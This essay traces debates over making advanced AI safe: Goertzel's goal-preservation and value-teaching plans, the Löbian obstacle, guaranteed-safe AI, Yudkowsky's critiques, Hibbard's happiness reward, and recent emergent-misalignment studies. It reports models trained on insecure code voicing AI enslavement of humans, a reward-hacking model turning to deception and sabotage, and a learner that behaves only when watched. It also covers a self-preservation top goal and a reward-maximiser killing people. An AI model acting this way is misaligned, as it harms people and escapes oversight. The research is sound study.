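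In March Goertzel described the approach as "not extraordinarily impractical", since OpenCog could supply the first Searcher and Predictor. By October he was calling GOLEM "horribly computationally inefficient". His reply to a reader in March partly explains the difference. He wrote that building the design with rigorous methods would be as infeasible as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. If it were built with heuristic search instead, he thought it unclear what one would have to assume to prove anything interesting.

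In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) gave "an informal but careful argument", not a proof, that the design may preserve its goals. He thought keeping a goal fixed was easier than updating it as the world changed while keeping to its spirit. The Goal Evaluator would have to do this updating, and the spirit of a goal is very subjective. If a second system of the same design did it instead, that system would need a parent system to update its own goal, and the chain would have to end somewhere, perhaps with a human. Goertzel was still working on the problem in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), where he treated controlled change in the goals as an alternative to keeping them stable.

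### Hibbard and Legg on what nobody can prove

In his June 2006 exchange with Yudkowsky, Hibbard wrote that he did not think perpetual friendliness could be proved, so "more likely" was "about as good as it gets". He also thought that wanting to prove a design would never violate certain invariants fitted badly with reinforcement learning, because effective learning algorithms rely on things like genetic mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas".

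An AI could generate candidate rewrites of itself by any method and install only those that passed a strict check, much as a mathematician may guess a theorem but still has to prove it. The drawback is that the AI would have to discard any good ideas it couldn't prove safe, while a competitor with lower standards could use them. By 2014 Hibbard was proposing that designers estimate the probability of failure and minimise it.

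Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, went further and tried to show that proof was impossible, sketching an argument on his blog in 2006. *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, a 2016 post by Artir, a blogger who shared his pessimism, describes the sketch as one that "wasn't solid". According to a reader of that post, Legg's main idea was that a proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would also prove that it is powerful, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

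Legg (2006) did establish a related result about prediction in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* The paper showed that a program able to learn to predict very complex sequences must itself be complex. Gregory Chaitin had already shown that any consistent formal system has a limit above which it cannot prove that a particular program is complex. Sufficiently powerful predictors exist, but mathematicians cannot prove that a particular program is one, because that would also prove that its complexity is above the limit.

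Artir's reader pointed out that this result doesn't prove Friendly AI is impossible. Designers could assume the AI is powerful and try to prove only that it would then be safe. Yudkowsky's theorem about preserving a goal has roughly this form, since it doesn't require anyone to prove how clever the AI is. Legg's result is still a problem for anyone who hoped to derive a powerful AGI from first principles.

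### What MIRI claimed for proof in 2013

Muehlhauser set out the institute's position in the 2013 MIRI post, using examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a certain large number. Cryptographers call such systems "provably secure", but nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

The security requirements may also leave something out. Ron Rivest soon noticed that Rabin's system was much easier to break if an attacker could trick a user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Other attackers have exploited error messages, or measured how much power a computer used while decrypting. Proofs can also be wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature with a four-page security proof, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the signature was easy to break.

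Muehlhauser concluded that no AGI could be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because its designers could never be certain that they had specified friendliness correctly or that their proof had no errors. In his summary of the institute's message, "If we prove it correct, it might work", but without a proof it definitely would not. The cryptographic examples support the claim that a proof doesn't guarantee success well, but the post gives no argument for the much stronger claim that an AGI without one would definitely fail.

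He also wrote that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly", and that he had found no example of Yudkowsky using it. A year later he added several passages sent by a reader, including one from October 2008 in which Yudkowsky wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI". The phrase used by critics such as Goertzel therefore had some basis in Yudkowsky's own writing.

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, also raised the worry that any working AGI would have to differ greatly from the clean mathematical theory behind it. MIRI's partial answer was that designers might build only the top "control" layer in a form that allowed proofs. It did not expect to verify an entire AGI.

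### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty that would remain even if the hardware worked perfectly and the goal was right. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors much like itself, with the same goal, which are willing to do so in turn, like a repeating pattern on a floor. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

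Let T be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". One might expect T to prove □φ → φ for every φ, meaning that whatever T proves is true. Löb showed that T can do so only for statements φ that it already proves. The result follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

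1. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.
2. Add "not φ" to T as a new axiom and call the result T′. T′ then proves "not □φ", in other words that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, adding "not φ" to it creates no contradiction. So T′ proves that T′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must therefore be inconsistent.
5. If adding "not φ" to T creates a contradiction, T already proves φ.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule.

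1. The agent knows that its successor will take an action *b* only after proving in T that *b* is safe.
2. Before building the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
3. It therefore has to get from "T proves that *b* is safe" to "*b* is safe", for actions that it has not examined.
4. By Löb's theorem, T allows this step only for actions that T already proves safe.

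The agent would itself have to prove each of the successor's possible actions safe, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer agent. This is strange, because the two agents accept exactly the same proofs. The first agent would trust any proof it saw, but it cannot prove in advance that all the successor's proofs are trustworthy.

One way around this is to give the first agent a stronger system, made up of T and an axiom stating that T's proofs are reliable. The agent can then approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can approve only agents that use a still weaker system. An agent that starts with 100 such axioms, each stating that the system before it is reliable, runs out of them after 100 generations, far fewer than a billion.

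Another option is for the agent to check only that its successor follows the same rule, not that the rule is sound. The agent can prove this, but it could then never improve its own logic, and it would be building the successor without the proof of safety it requires for all its other actions.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but thought that these only partly solved the underlying problem. They had only a very crude solution for agents that reason with probabilities, as any real AGI would have to. Critics doubted that the obstacle would ever matter in practice, since programmers routinely prove facts about programs even though no general method can decide such facts. That reply is reasonable when the program already exists, but weaker when an AI has to approve a successor whose reasoning it cannot follow in advance.

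### What became of the programme

MIRI presented this work as an early step. In October 2013, Yudkowsky said his next task was to "describe a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible", according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*. Soares and Fallenstein later set out the institute's technical agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They put the problem of trusting a smarter successor under "Vingean Reflection", named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which was one of four topics under the heading "Highly Reliable Agent Designs". They covered error-tolerant designs and value specification in separate sections.

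MIRI also began other research directions in 2017 and reported in 2020 that they had largely failed. That verdict did not apply to the work on Löb's theorem. The tiling problem remains open, and some of the people working on it have left MIRI. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* index includes a preliminary attempt at a probabilistic version, a post on why another version is hard, and Abram Demski's "Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding".

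*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of undated working notes that builds on a result from 2025, considers an agent that is slightly wrong about what its future self will choose. The error carries over into the final result without growing, but the agent may never tile unless it reduces the error towards zero by learning.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Since 2023 other researchers have revived the idea of proof under the name "guaranteed safe AI". They want to prove that an AI's actions will stay within acceptable limits in the outside world, which Yudkowsky had said his proof would not show. The approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification within the model.

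Omohundro, who had argued in 2008 that AI systems would protect their goals, wrote one of the manifestos for provable safety with the physicist Max Tegmark. *Provably safe systems* (2023) starts from the observation that an AGI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions. Omohundro and Tegmark want safety built into both the AGI and the physical and digital infrastructure around it. They also think researchers are too quick to accept neural networks as inscrutable, and hope to extract what a network has learned and represent it formally so that people can reason about it.

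In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up a similar idea. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. The full text predicts that it will "eventually be possible" to build models that people can audit and that comprehensively capture the physical and social conditions for human flourishing. In August 2026 the agency moved this work into a broader area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

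Goertzel's objection about physics is much stronger here than it was against Yudkowsky, because the proof is now only as good as the model of the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers treat their predictions about real-world systems as estimates, never as guarantees. An estimate that a DNA synthesis machine will produce a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is far less useful than a guarantee that it never will. In the discussion under that paper, a reader distinguished between proving that software resists attack and proving that it threatens nothing else. For the second, the designers would have to write down every way the software's actions might harm the rest of the world.

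Defenders of the approach reply that the alternatives are worse. Testers who attack a system can find flaws but can't show that none remain, and a powerful AI might find the ones they missed. The defenders also expect AI systems that are good at mathematics to make proofs much easier to produce. That would remove the difficulty Yudkowsky described in 2005, when people still had to choose the intermediate steps for the machine. But easier proofs would not show whether the model had left out the fact about DNA that mattered.

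## Teaching values by stages, as with a child

Goertzel doubted that a proof could make an AGI safe. He proposed instead that people raise the AGI in a virtual world or a robot body, so that it would pick up their values by living among them. In a 2002 essay, he had already suggested instilling values through explicit programming combined with "experiential teaching". He developed the idea over the next decade, first with Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, a colleague at Novamente, and then with Joel Pitt, who worked on OpenCog. Programming remained part of the plan, and by 2015 Goertzel was listing eight goals that programmers would supply before the lessons began.

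### What a list of rules leaves out

In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* (2007), Bugaj and Goertzel tried to turn "I will not harm humans" into a rule that a machine could follow. That wording gives no guidance when one person attacks another, so they added that the AGI should defend the victim with as little harm as possible and try to preserve the greatest number of people. But people have committed genocide in the name of bettering humanity. A ban on striking first seems to help, but it doesn't resolve cases where someone strikes first because an enemy has announced a plan to destroy them. If the rule covers all sentient beings, the AGI also has to decide whether it must preserve its earlier version after an upgrade.

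Bugaj and Goertzel concluded that no fixed set of rules would cover every case, and that much of human ethics lies in knowing how to apply a principle in a particular situation. People pass this skill on through shared experience, and the two researchers thought an AGI would have to learn it the same way.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) went further and matched each of six kinds of memory with a kind of ethical knowledge and a way of communicating.

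| Memory | Ethical knowledge | How a teacher can convey it |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Judging a situation by similar past ones | Acting out or evoking a scene |
| Sensorimotor | Feeling what another person feels by mirroring them | Making an image or sound that recreates an experience |
| Declarative | Reasoning from principles | Language |
| Procedural | Habits of doing right, even without knowing the reasons | Demonstrating an action for the learner to imitate |
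| Attentional | Noticing when a situation calls for ethical thought | Pointing something out |
| Intentional | Managing one's own goals, such as judging when ends justify means | Explaining what one is trying to do |

A written moral code mostly supplies declarative knowledge. Someone can know that it is wrong to humiliate people and still not notice that a joke has humiliated a colleague. This gap was Goertzel's main reason for teaching values. He and Pitt proposed the pairing of memory with ethics themselves, and they expected other models of the mind to suggest other pairings. Their proposal is a good argument that rules aren't enough, but it doesn't show that a machine with all six kinds of memory would use them as people do.

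### Four stages of ethical development

At the AGI-08 workshop in 2008, Goertzel and Bugaj presented a theory of the stages through which an AGI's ethics might develop. They borrowed from four psychologists. Jean Piaget had studied how children's reasoning changes with age, and William Perry had studied how students come to see knowledge as less certain. Lawrence Kohlberg had described stages of reasoning about justice. Carol Gilligan had put empathy and personal relationships at the centre of ethics.

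Goertzel and Bugaj thought a grown-up ethics had to combine Kohlberg's logic with Gilligan's empathy. The stages, as Goertzel and Pitt reprinted them, are roughly these:

| Stage | Kind of thinking | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Infantile to early concrete | Shows empathy erratically and has no consistent regard for other people's rights or feelings |
| Conventional | Concrete | Follows the Golden Rule as common sense, grasps fairness and law, and empathises mainly with those like itself |
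| Mature | Formal, able to handle abstractions | Organises its principles into a system, extends empathy by reasoning to those unlike itself, and judges when not to follow empathy |
| Enlightened | Reflexive, able to examine itself | Gives up moral certainty, distrusts its own biases, revises even its deepest beliefs, and watches itself for lapses |

To leave the pre-ethical stage, a system needs some theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. At the conventional stage this ability is still limited, so a system might try to comfort a sad playmate with the toy it would want itself. A system at the mature stage could work out that the playmate would rather be left alone.

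Goertzel and Pitt meant the stages to guide the teacher. They thought a lecture on the nature of justice would be wasted on an AGI that had not yet learned to share, because it would have no experience to connect the words to. They also made the mature stage more demanding than in 2008 by requiring all six kinds of ethical knowledge to work together.

However, a machine may not develop in this order. Children can usually read facial expressions long before they can follow a formal argument, but a computer might well follow the argument first. The psychologists had studied people, and Goertzel and his colleagues had no AGI to test whether the sequence applied to machines.

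The enlightened stage also conflicts with Yudkowsky's aim of building an AI that keeps the same goal every time it rewrites itself. Goertzel and Bugaj thought the most ethically advanced mind would be open to changing its deepest ethical beliefs in response to experience, reason or empathy.

### The virtual child and its teachers

OpenCog planned to teach its AGI in a game world. Human players would act as teachers to a character controlled by the AGI, talking to it, setting it ethical problems and reacting to its choices. The AGI could also watch them reward or scold other characters. At first, its goals would incline it to seek its teacher's approval.

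The AGI would store these episodes, look for patterns in them, and use probabilistic logic to apply the patterns to new situations. Another component would do roughly the job that Goertzel and Pitt attributed to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another animal act. If a familiar player became upset, the component would bring a representation of that emotion to the AGI's attention. The AGI could later apply what it had learned to strangers. Teachers would have to repeat the lessons in every game world and for every robot body until the AGI had enough varied experience to find what the lessons had in common.

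The teachers had rules to follow as well:

- They should visibly live by their own principles, in situations that mean something to the AGI.
- They should teach an ethics that is relevant to the AGI's own life.
- They should combine thought experiments with real decisions, for which they reward or reproach the AGI, and explain why.

Bugaj and Goertzel had insisted on the first rule in 2007 because they expected early AGIs to learn largely by imitation, so a hypocritical teacher would teach hypocrisy. Goertzel and Pitt added that an AGI might also learn something by asking about an apparent inconsistency. For example, a teacher who breaks a promise in order to help someone who is hurt hasn't necessarily abandoned the principle of keeping promises.

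Bugaj and Goertzel also wanted people to treat the AGI ethically. They saw Isaac Asimov's law that robots must obey humans as a call for slavery, and they feared that rigid restraints would make the AGI something like a malicious teenager rebelling against its parents.

OpenCog was not close to this stage by 2012, and its experiments did not test the ethical curriculum. Its game characters were motivated according to a theory by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, with demands such as maintaining energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they had not chosen the social demands to promote friendliness, and that for the moment they were studying how the demands affected one another.

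### Which goals came built in

Goertzel and Pitt recommended giving an AGI one or more explicit "top goals", from which it would derive subgoals using its own intelligence, perhaps with help from its teachers. These goals would govern a significant part of its activity, though not all. Goertzel and Pitt did not want to copy human motivation, because people drop their goals, pursue several conflicting ones at once, and often misjudge what they want. People also tend to abuse power when nobody is watching.

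In *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), Goertzel gave a first list of top goals:

- **Joy:** as much pleasure as possible for sentient beings across the universe.
- **Growth:** the creation of new patterns.
- **Choice:** the ability of sentient beings to make choices.
- **Continuity:** the persistence of patterns over time, as a counterweight to growth.
- **Novelty:** new information in the system's own perceptions, actions and thoughts.
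- **Human fulfilment:** how pleased and fulfilled people as a whole appear to be.
- **Human pleasure with the AGI:** how pleased people appear to be with the system itself.
- **Self-preservation:** keeping the system, or its natural successors, in existence.

Programmers would choose the weights. They might define novelty with a formula, but Goertzel thought they should state most of the goals in ordinary language, because human values are ambiguous in much the same way as the words for them. They would also tell the AGI not to obsess over the wording and to treat the words as references to ideas in human culture.

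The AGI's programmers might give it the goal of human fulfilment, but it would have to learn nearly everything else from people, including that they don't like others reading their diaries, that they sometimes want comfort more than advice, and that customs differ between families. Goertzel was therefore also specifying goals, but much more loosely than Yudkowsky thought safe.

Goertzel saw a weakness in this arrangement. A top goal such as novelty may be too hard to calculate, so the system will pursue an approximation to it. If the approximation is bad, the system could wrongly believe that it is finding novelty and that a better approximation wouldn't help. He thought the same could happen with human fulfilment. For example, an AGI that judged fulfilment by how often people thanked it might see little reason to look for a better measure.

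He was also willing to let the system change its top goals. He thought a highly advanced mind might develop a contorted psychology if it were forced to keep goals given to it by much more primitive minds. His example was humanity, which has surrounded its evolved drive to reproduce with romantic love, birth control and Hello Kitty.

He also did not expect an AGI to copy human values exactly. An AGI that reasoned consistently would probably not care more about a starving child in front of it than about one on the other side of the world. He expected it to favour modern values over older, more tribal ones, and acknowledged that the resulting outlook was essentially his own. This is a difficulty for a plan meant to teach an AGI the values of people in general.

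### How much depended on a slow start

The first three of Goertzel and Pitt's nine measures were cognitive design, ethical instruction and stable goals. The two claimed only that all nine together would improve the odds, by an amount nobody could estimate, and offered no guarantee.

Two of the other measures concerned whose values the AGI would receive. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to connect it closely to the Internet, where many people could train it at once, and to build tools that would help people with opposing views reach agreement. By then they had renamed Coherent Aggregated Volition "Coherent Blended Volition", because readers kept mistaking it for an average of people's views. A blend was supposed to keep enough of each view's essentials for everyone to accept it. Their model was a method of conflict resolution in which opponents work through possible futures together in detail, which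 negotiators had used in South Africa as apartheid ended. They wanted people to do most of the work that CEV would leave to software, and they thought this would be easier to arrange.

The remaining measures mainly concerned pace and timing. Self-improvement should begin slowly, with people closely involved. A community of AGIs with similar ethics could correct a member that went astray. Ethical theory should advance alongside the software, and developers should start early, while slow computers still limited progress.

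A hard takeoff would undermine much of this. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a community of AGIs would not protect against one member that suddenly became far more powerful than the rest. Bugaj and Goertzel had written in 2007 that if a hard takeoff is coming, empathy and ethical reasoning must already be in the code at launch. They proposed doing the teaching earlier, in a version with capped intelligence, and called any team that skipped this step "truly irresponsible". The full system would then have to keep what the capped one had learned, which is again the problem of goal preservation.

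### The detached lever

Yudkowsky's objection does not depend on the speed of takeoff. In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), he retold a scene from an old television series in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. They give their own ship the same ability by moving a lever from the alien ship's bridge to theirs. Yudkowsky thought that people who proposed to raise an AI with kind but occasionally strict parents were making the same mistake. Like the lever, loving parents have their effect only through other machinery, which in their case is inside a human child.

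People overlook the machinery, he argued, because it is the same in practically every child, while upbringings differ. He compared this with an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather. The animal needs genes for the coat and further genes for sensing the cold and responding to it, so its design is more complicated than that of an animal with a permanent coat, though an onlooker may credit only the cold. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of half-formed languages end up speaking a language with a proper grammar, which they can't have copied from the adults. A lizard would learn little from a college education because it lacks the machinery to make use of the teaching.

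Yudkowsky made a similar argument about kindness. Natural selection, he argued, gave people a tendency to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred because this benefited their ancestors. An AI would have no such tendency unless somebody designed it to. If its only aim were to maximise the number of paperclips, being raised by loving parents would not change that aim. He accepted that an AI must get some information from its environment, but thought the hard part was designing how it would respond. He complained that the word "learning" made this sound easy.

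Yudkowsky also claimed that programming an AI to be nice unconditionally would be easier than programming one that becomes nice if its parents are kind. This claim is much less convincing than the rest. A trait is simpler without a condition attached, but a photocopier is far simpler than the contents of all the books it can copy. If human values are as complicated as he said, designers may likewise find it easier to build something that can learn them than to write them out. He could reply that copying what kind people do is not the same as caring about anyone, so the disagreement is about how much special machinery caring requires.

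The inborn machinery for learning values may be simpler than Yudkowsky's phrase "line by line" suggests, though biology doesn't settle the question. The alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout argues that genes cannot specify a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death, because each brain learns the concept for itself and stores it differently. If so, evolution must influence people's values indirectly, through how they learn. A commenter on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a later written conversation, asked what evidence showed that evolution had needed to tune the human reward system specially to make values predictable. Neither point shows that the machinery is unnecessary.

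### One upbringing, two learners

Suppose two virtual children, A and B, have the same lessons. Each wants a toy that a playmate is holding, and getting it adds 5 points to the child's reward. When either child snatches the toy, the playmate cries and the teacher scolds the child, and the scolding subtracts 10 points. A's designers made it care about toys and scoldings. B's designers also made the playmate's distress subtract 8 points.

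If *q* is the chance that the teacher sees what happens, snatching the toy is worth 5 − 10*q* to A and 5 − 10*q* − 8 to B.

| | Teacher always watching (*q* = 1) | Teacher seldom watching (*q* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Learner A | −5 | +4 |
| Learner B | −13 | −4 |

In the classroom, both learners soon learn to leave the toy alone, and the teacher would give both the same good report. When the teacher is mostly out of the room, A takes the toy and B doesn't. Their lessons contained the same tears and scoldings, but the 8 came from B's designers.

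Human children differ in this way to some extent. In his conversation with Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander repeated a story that psychologists tell about children whose parents punish them for stealing. Most learn some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing", and a few learn only the second.

An OpenCog child that sought only its teacher's approval would be like A. The component modelled on mirror neurons would not change this by itself, because A could recognise the playmate's distress perfectly and still not care about it. To care, the system would need either a built-in goal such as human fulfilment or a design that led it to care about the feelings it had learned to recognise.

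### Goertzel's "mind children"

Goertzel answered that AGIs would be our "mind children". People would design them and bring them up, so it made little sense to treat them as minds drawn at random from all possible ones. In a 2015 post that IEET also carried, he agreed with Yudkowsky that an arbitrarily selected intelligence would be unlikely to respect human values in any detail, but his own claim was about one that people had raised. In a long review article, *Superintelligence* (Goertzel 2015), he also complained that Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the dangers of reward-maximising machines as dangers of AI in general. The example of a paperclip maximiser raised by loving parents would be a case of this, since Goertzel did not intend to build such a machine.

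He had already accepted much of the lever argument. In 2012 he and Pitt wrote that human empathy is rooted in an infant's physical contact with its parents, and even in the way people synchronise their breathing. They did not expect a human-like mind to develop human ethics if it had only a plastic body or a chat window, which was one of their reasons for giving OpenCog explicit goals.

The IEET post also contains his fullest argument that teaching would work, which he called the Value Learning Thesis. It applies to a system that meets three conditions:

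1. Its intelligence grows from below the human level up to the human level.
2. People teach it human values consistently and thoroughly as it grows, through real interactions as well as in the abstract.
3. It has little computing power to spare beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask.

He claimed that such a system will very likely end up genuinely holding human values. He argued that human values are so complicated that it is easier for a system with limited resources to have them than to fake them, much as a web of lies soon becomes hard to maintain. He added that people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it.

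The argument has some force against a system that is hiding different values, but much less against learner A, which has never pretended. A follows a simpler rule than its teachers intended, and that rule happened to fit every lesson. Limited computing power might even favour the simpler rule. Thorough teaching would help if it included situations in which A thought it was alone, but the teachers would have to think of them. The third condition would also stop holding once the AGI acquired more hardware.

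Goertzel allowed that the thesis might be truer of some designs than of others, and said that finding out which was an important research question. This is quite close to Yudkowsky's view that the main problem is designing how the learner responds. They still disagreed about whether designers could find a suitable response by experimenting with young AGIs, as Goertzel hoped, or needed to understand it beforehand.

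His second thesis, the Value Evolution Thesis, covers what happens after an AGI reaches human level. Goertzel considered an AGI that has human values, improves itself cautiously, and believes that a mind's patterns matter, not the material it runs on. He expected its descendants to resemble those of people with the same values who cautiously upgraded their own brains. He did not expect either group to keep present-day values, and this didn't worry him, since today's values would have seemed strange to people 2,000 years ago.

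The second thesis is only useful if the first is true. It also sets a lower standard than Yudkowsky did, because a future that people alive today would find incomprehensible would still count as a success if enhanced humans would have arrived at much the same place. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), Goertzel described both theses as "far from definitively proven", but still thought them sounder than Bostrom's reasons for alarm.

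### Written values and trained models

Developers of large language models now train a network on an enormous quantity of human writing and then shape its behaviour with the help of documents in ordinary language, an approach that neither man quite proposed. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using written principles, then trained it on the improved answers. In a second stage, a model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices supplied the reward signal. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 is much longer, gives reasons for most of its guidance and contains only a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out whose instructions take priority and illustrates the intended behaviour with examples.

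This is fairly close to Goertzel's idea of stating goals in natural language and asking the system not to fixate on the words. It also weakens Yudkowsky's comparison of the word "apple" in an old-fashioned AI's database to a lever with nothing attached. In a language model, the words "honest" and "kind" are connected to much that the model has learned from human writing. But the developers did not design those connections, and they can't easily predict how a given lesson will affect them.

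In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI's relation to humanity. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave practically none. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

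Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and models trained on insecure code that a user had requested for a computer security class mostly did not either. The code was equally bad in that version, but the assistant was no longer deceiving anybody. So the model's broader behaviour seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's character.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues soon reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced much of it to an internal pattern they called a "toxic persona".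 Training the model on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that after a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in other settings. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear.

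Bugaj and Goertzel warned in 2007 that a learner would draw conclusions from its teachers' conduct that the teachers never intended, and these experiments support that warning quite well. The experiments also support Yudkowsky's claim that the result of a lesson depends on the learner's internal workings. A child told that cheating was fine might well grow up less honest, but the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained responded in nearly the opposite way, which they could learn only by running the experiment.

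## Rewarding an AI for human happiness: Hibbard's proposal and its retraction

In the example of the two virtual children, learner B left the toy alone because its designers had made a playmate's distress reduce its reward. Bill Hibbard wanted that kind of reward alone to shape how a superintelligent machine behaved towards the world. People's happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had just done, and their unhappiness would discourage it. He published versions of this idea in 2001, 2004 and 2008, then a short note in September 2012 explaining what was wrong with it.

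### Love as a built-in reward

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, described the design in a column for a computer graphics magazine. He rejected Asimov's laws of robotics because laws are ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply, and he did not like the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". A machine that learns needs something to mark outcomes as good or bad, and in people emotions do this. He therefore proposed that designers choose the machine's emotions, starting with unconditional love for all humans. They would do it in three steps:

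1. Engineers train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. They hard-wire the result into a much more capable learning machine, which then gets positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy.
3. The capable machine learns to predict how happy people will be in the future, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and those predictions also act as rewards. Predictions of people's health and wealth could do the same.

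The content of the reward comes from examples, but once the engineers have installed it, the capable machine plays no part in deciding what counts as happiness. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard wrote that so much depended on getting these emotions right because a machine will be able to know billions of people well, whereas a person can know only about 200.

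Hibbard recognised that a carelessly chosen reward might lead a machine to kill people. If nine people have a happiness of +5 and a tenth has −5, the average is 4. The tenth person's death would raise it to 5, so a machine that maximises average happiness would have a reason to kill that person. Hibbard instead took as his model a mother, who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it. He also wanted the machine to have no interests of its own, since people would not understand its thoughts well enough to notice when its interests conflicted with theirs.

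In his 2004 paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard made the comparison with a mother more precise. He thought the machine should probably give unhappiness much more weight than happiness. It should also weight long-term happiness heavily, so that it would not give people brief pleasure that led to years of misery. And it might go on counting people after they died, at the lowest possible score. If that score is −10, the death of the tenth person lowers the average from 4 to (45 − 10)/10 = 3.5, so the machine no longer has a reason to kill that person. Hibbard did not discuss one odd side effect of this change. Everyone who is born will presumably die and then count at the lowest score forever, so the machine has a reason to discourage births unless it can abolish death.

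The main change in 2004 was to the recogniser. Hibbard thought that one trained once and then frozen might go out of date, especially in a world that intelligent machines were changing. He now wanted two sets of learning processes to run together:

- **Recognition:** one set keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and its reinforcement comes from the agreement of the people it currently recognises.
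- **Behaviour:** the other learns how to act in the world, and its reinforcement is people's happiness, as the recognition processes currently judge it.

If teenagers began using a cheerful-looking gesture to express despair, a frozen recogniser would keep scoring it as joy, but the teenagers could correct the new recogniser. Hibbard regarded this version as a replacement for the first, and in June 2006 he asked Yudkowsky to criticise it instead of the 2001 column.

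But the new recogniser depends on those it has already accepted as people, so a group it wrongly left out could not easily get included. The machine also acts on the people whose agreement trains it, so its reward would rise if it could talk them into calling themselves happy. Hibbard compared the arrangement to the way human beings keep learning to read each other's expressions, but few people have the power to remake everyone whose expressions they are reading.

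### Who would choose the values

Hibbard considered the exact weights a political matter. In 2001 he expected intelligent machines within about 100 years and thought banning them was hopeless, because the prospect of wealth without work was too tempting. But he thought voters would support a law requiring such machines to love everyone, just as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

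Without such a law, the self-interested builders he feared would choose an AI's values. In May 2003 Hibbard warned on the SL4 list that an AI built to maximise profits might empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory might kill a great many people. Besides government regulation, he wanted the people who taught young AIs to be screened the way people who control major weapons are.

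Yudkowsky had told him the day before that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that people today are probably barbarians by the standards of any decent future, as the people of 1900 are by ours, so no civilisation should fix its own morality for the next billion years. Builders should instead give the AI the human capacity for moral improvement, using a method that represents the whole species. He thought builders who committed to this would have no reason to quarrel with anyone over the AI's values. Anyone who merely wanted an obedient AI would not understand the problem well enough to get one, and people fighting over what to order it to do were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

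He also thought Hibbard's regulations assumed a different kind of AI, one that arrives gradually, in many places at once, with settings that an official could read and voters could dispute. He was willing to leave an AI like that to ordinary politics. He worried instead about a hard takeoff, perhaps started by people with enormous computers and little idea of what they were doing. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to write the same guidelines themselves.

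Hibbard replied that officials regulate nuclear power although the physics is difficult, and that Americans had used the democratic process to stop the building of new plants because they doubted that the plants were safe. He argued that unsafe AI was certain without regulation, but did not claim that regulation would guarantee safe AI. The argument ended on bad terms later that month, when Yudkowsky wrote that Congress could not understand how little it knew, and Hibbard replied that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or SIAI.

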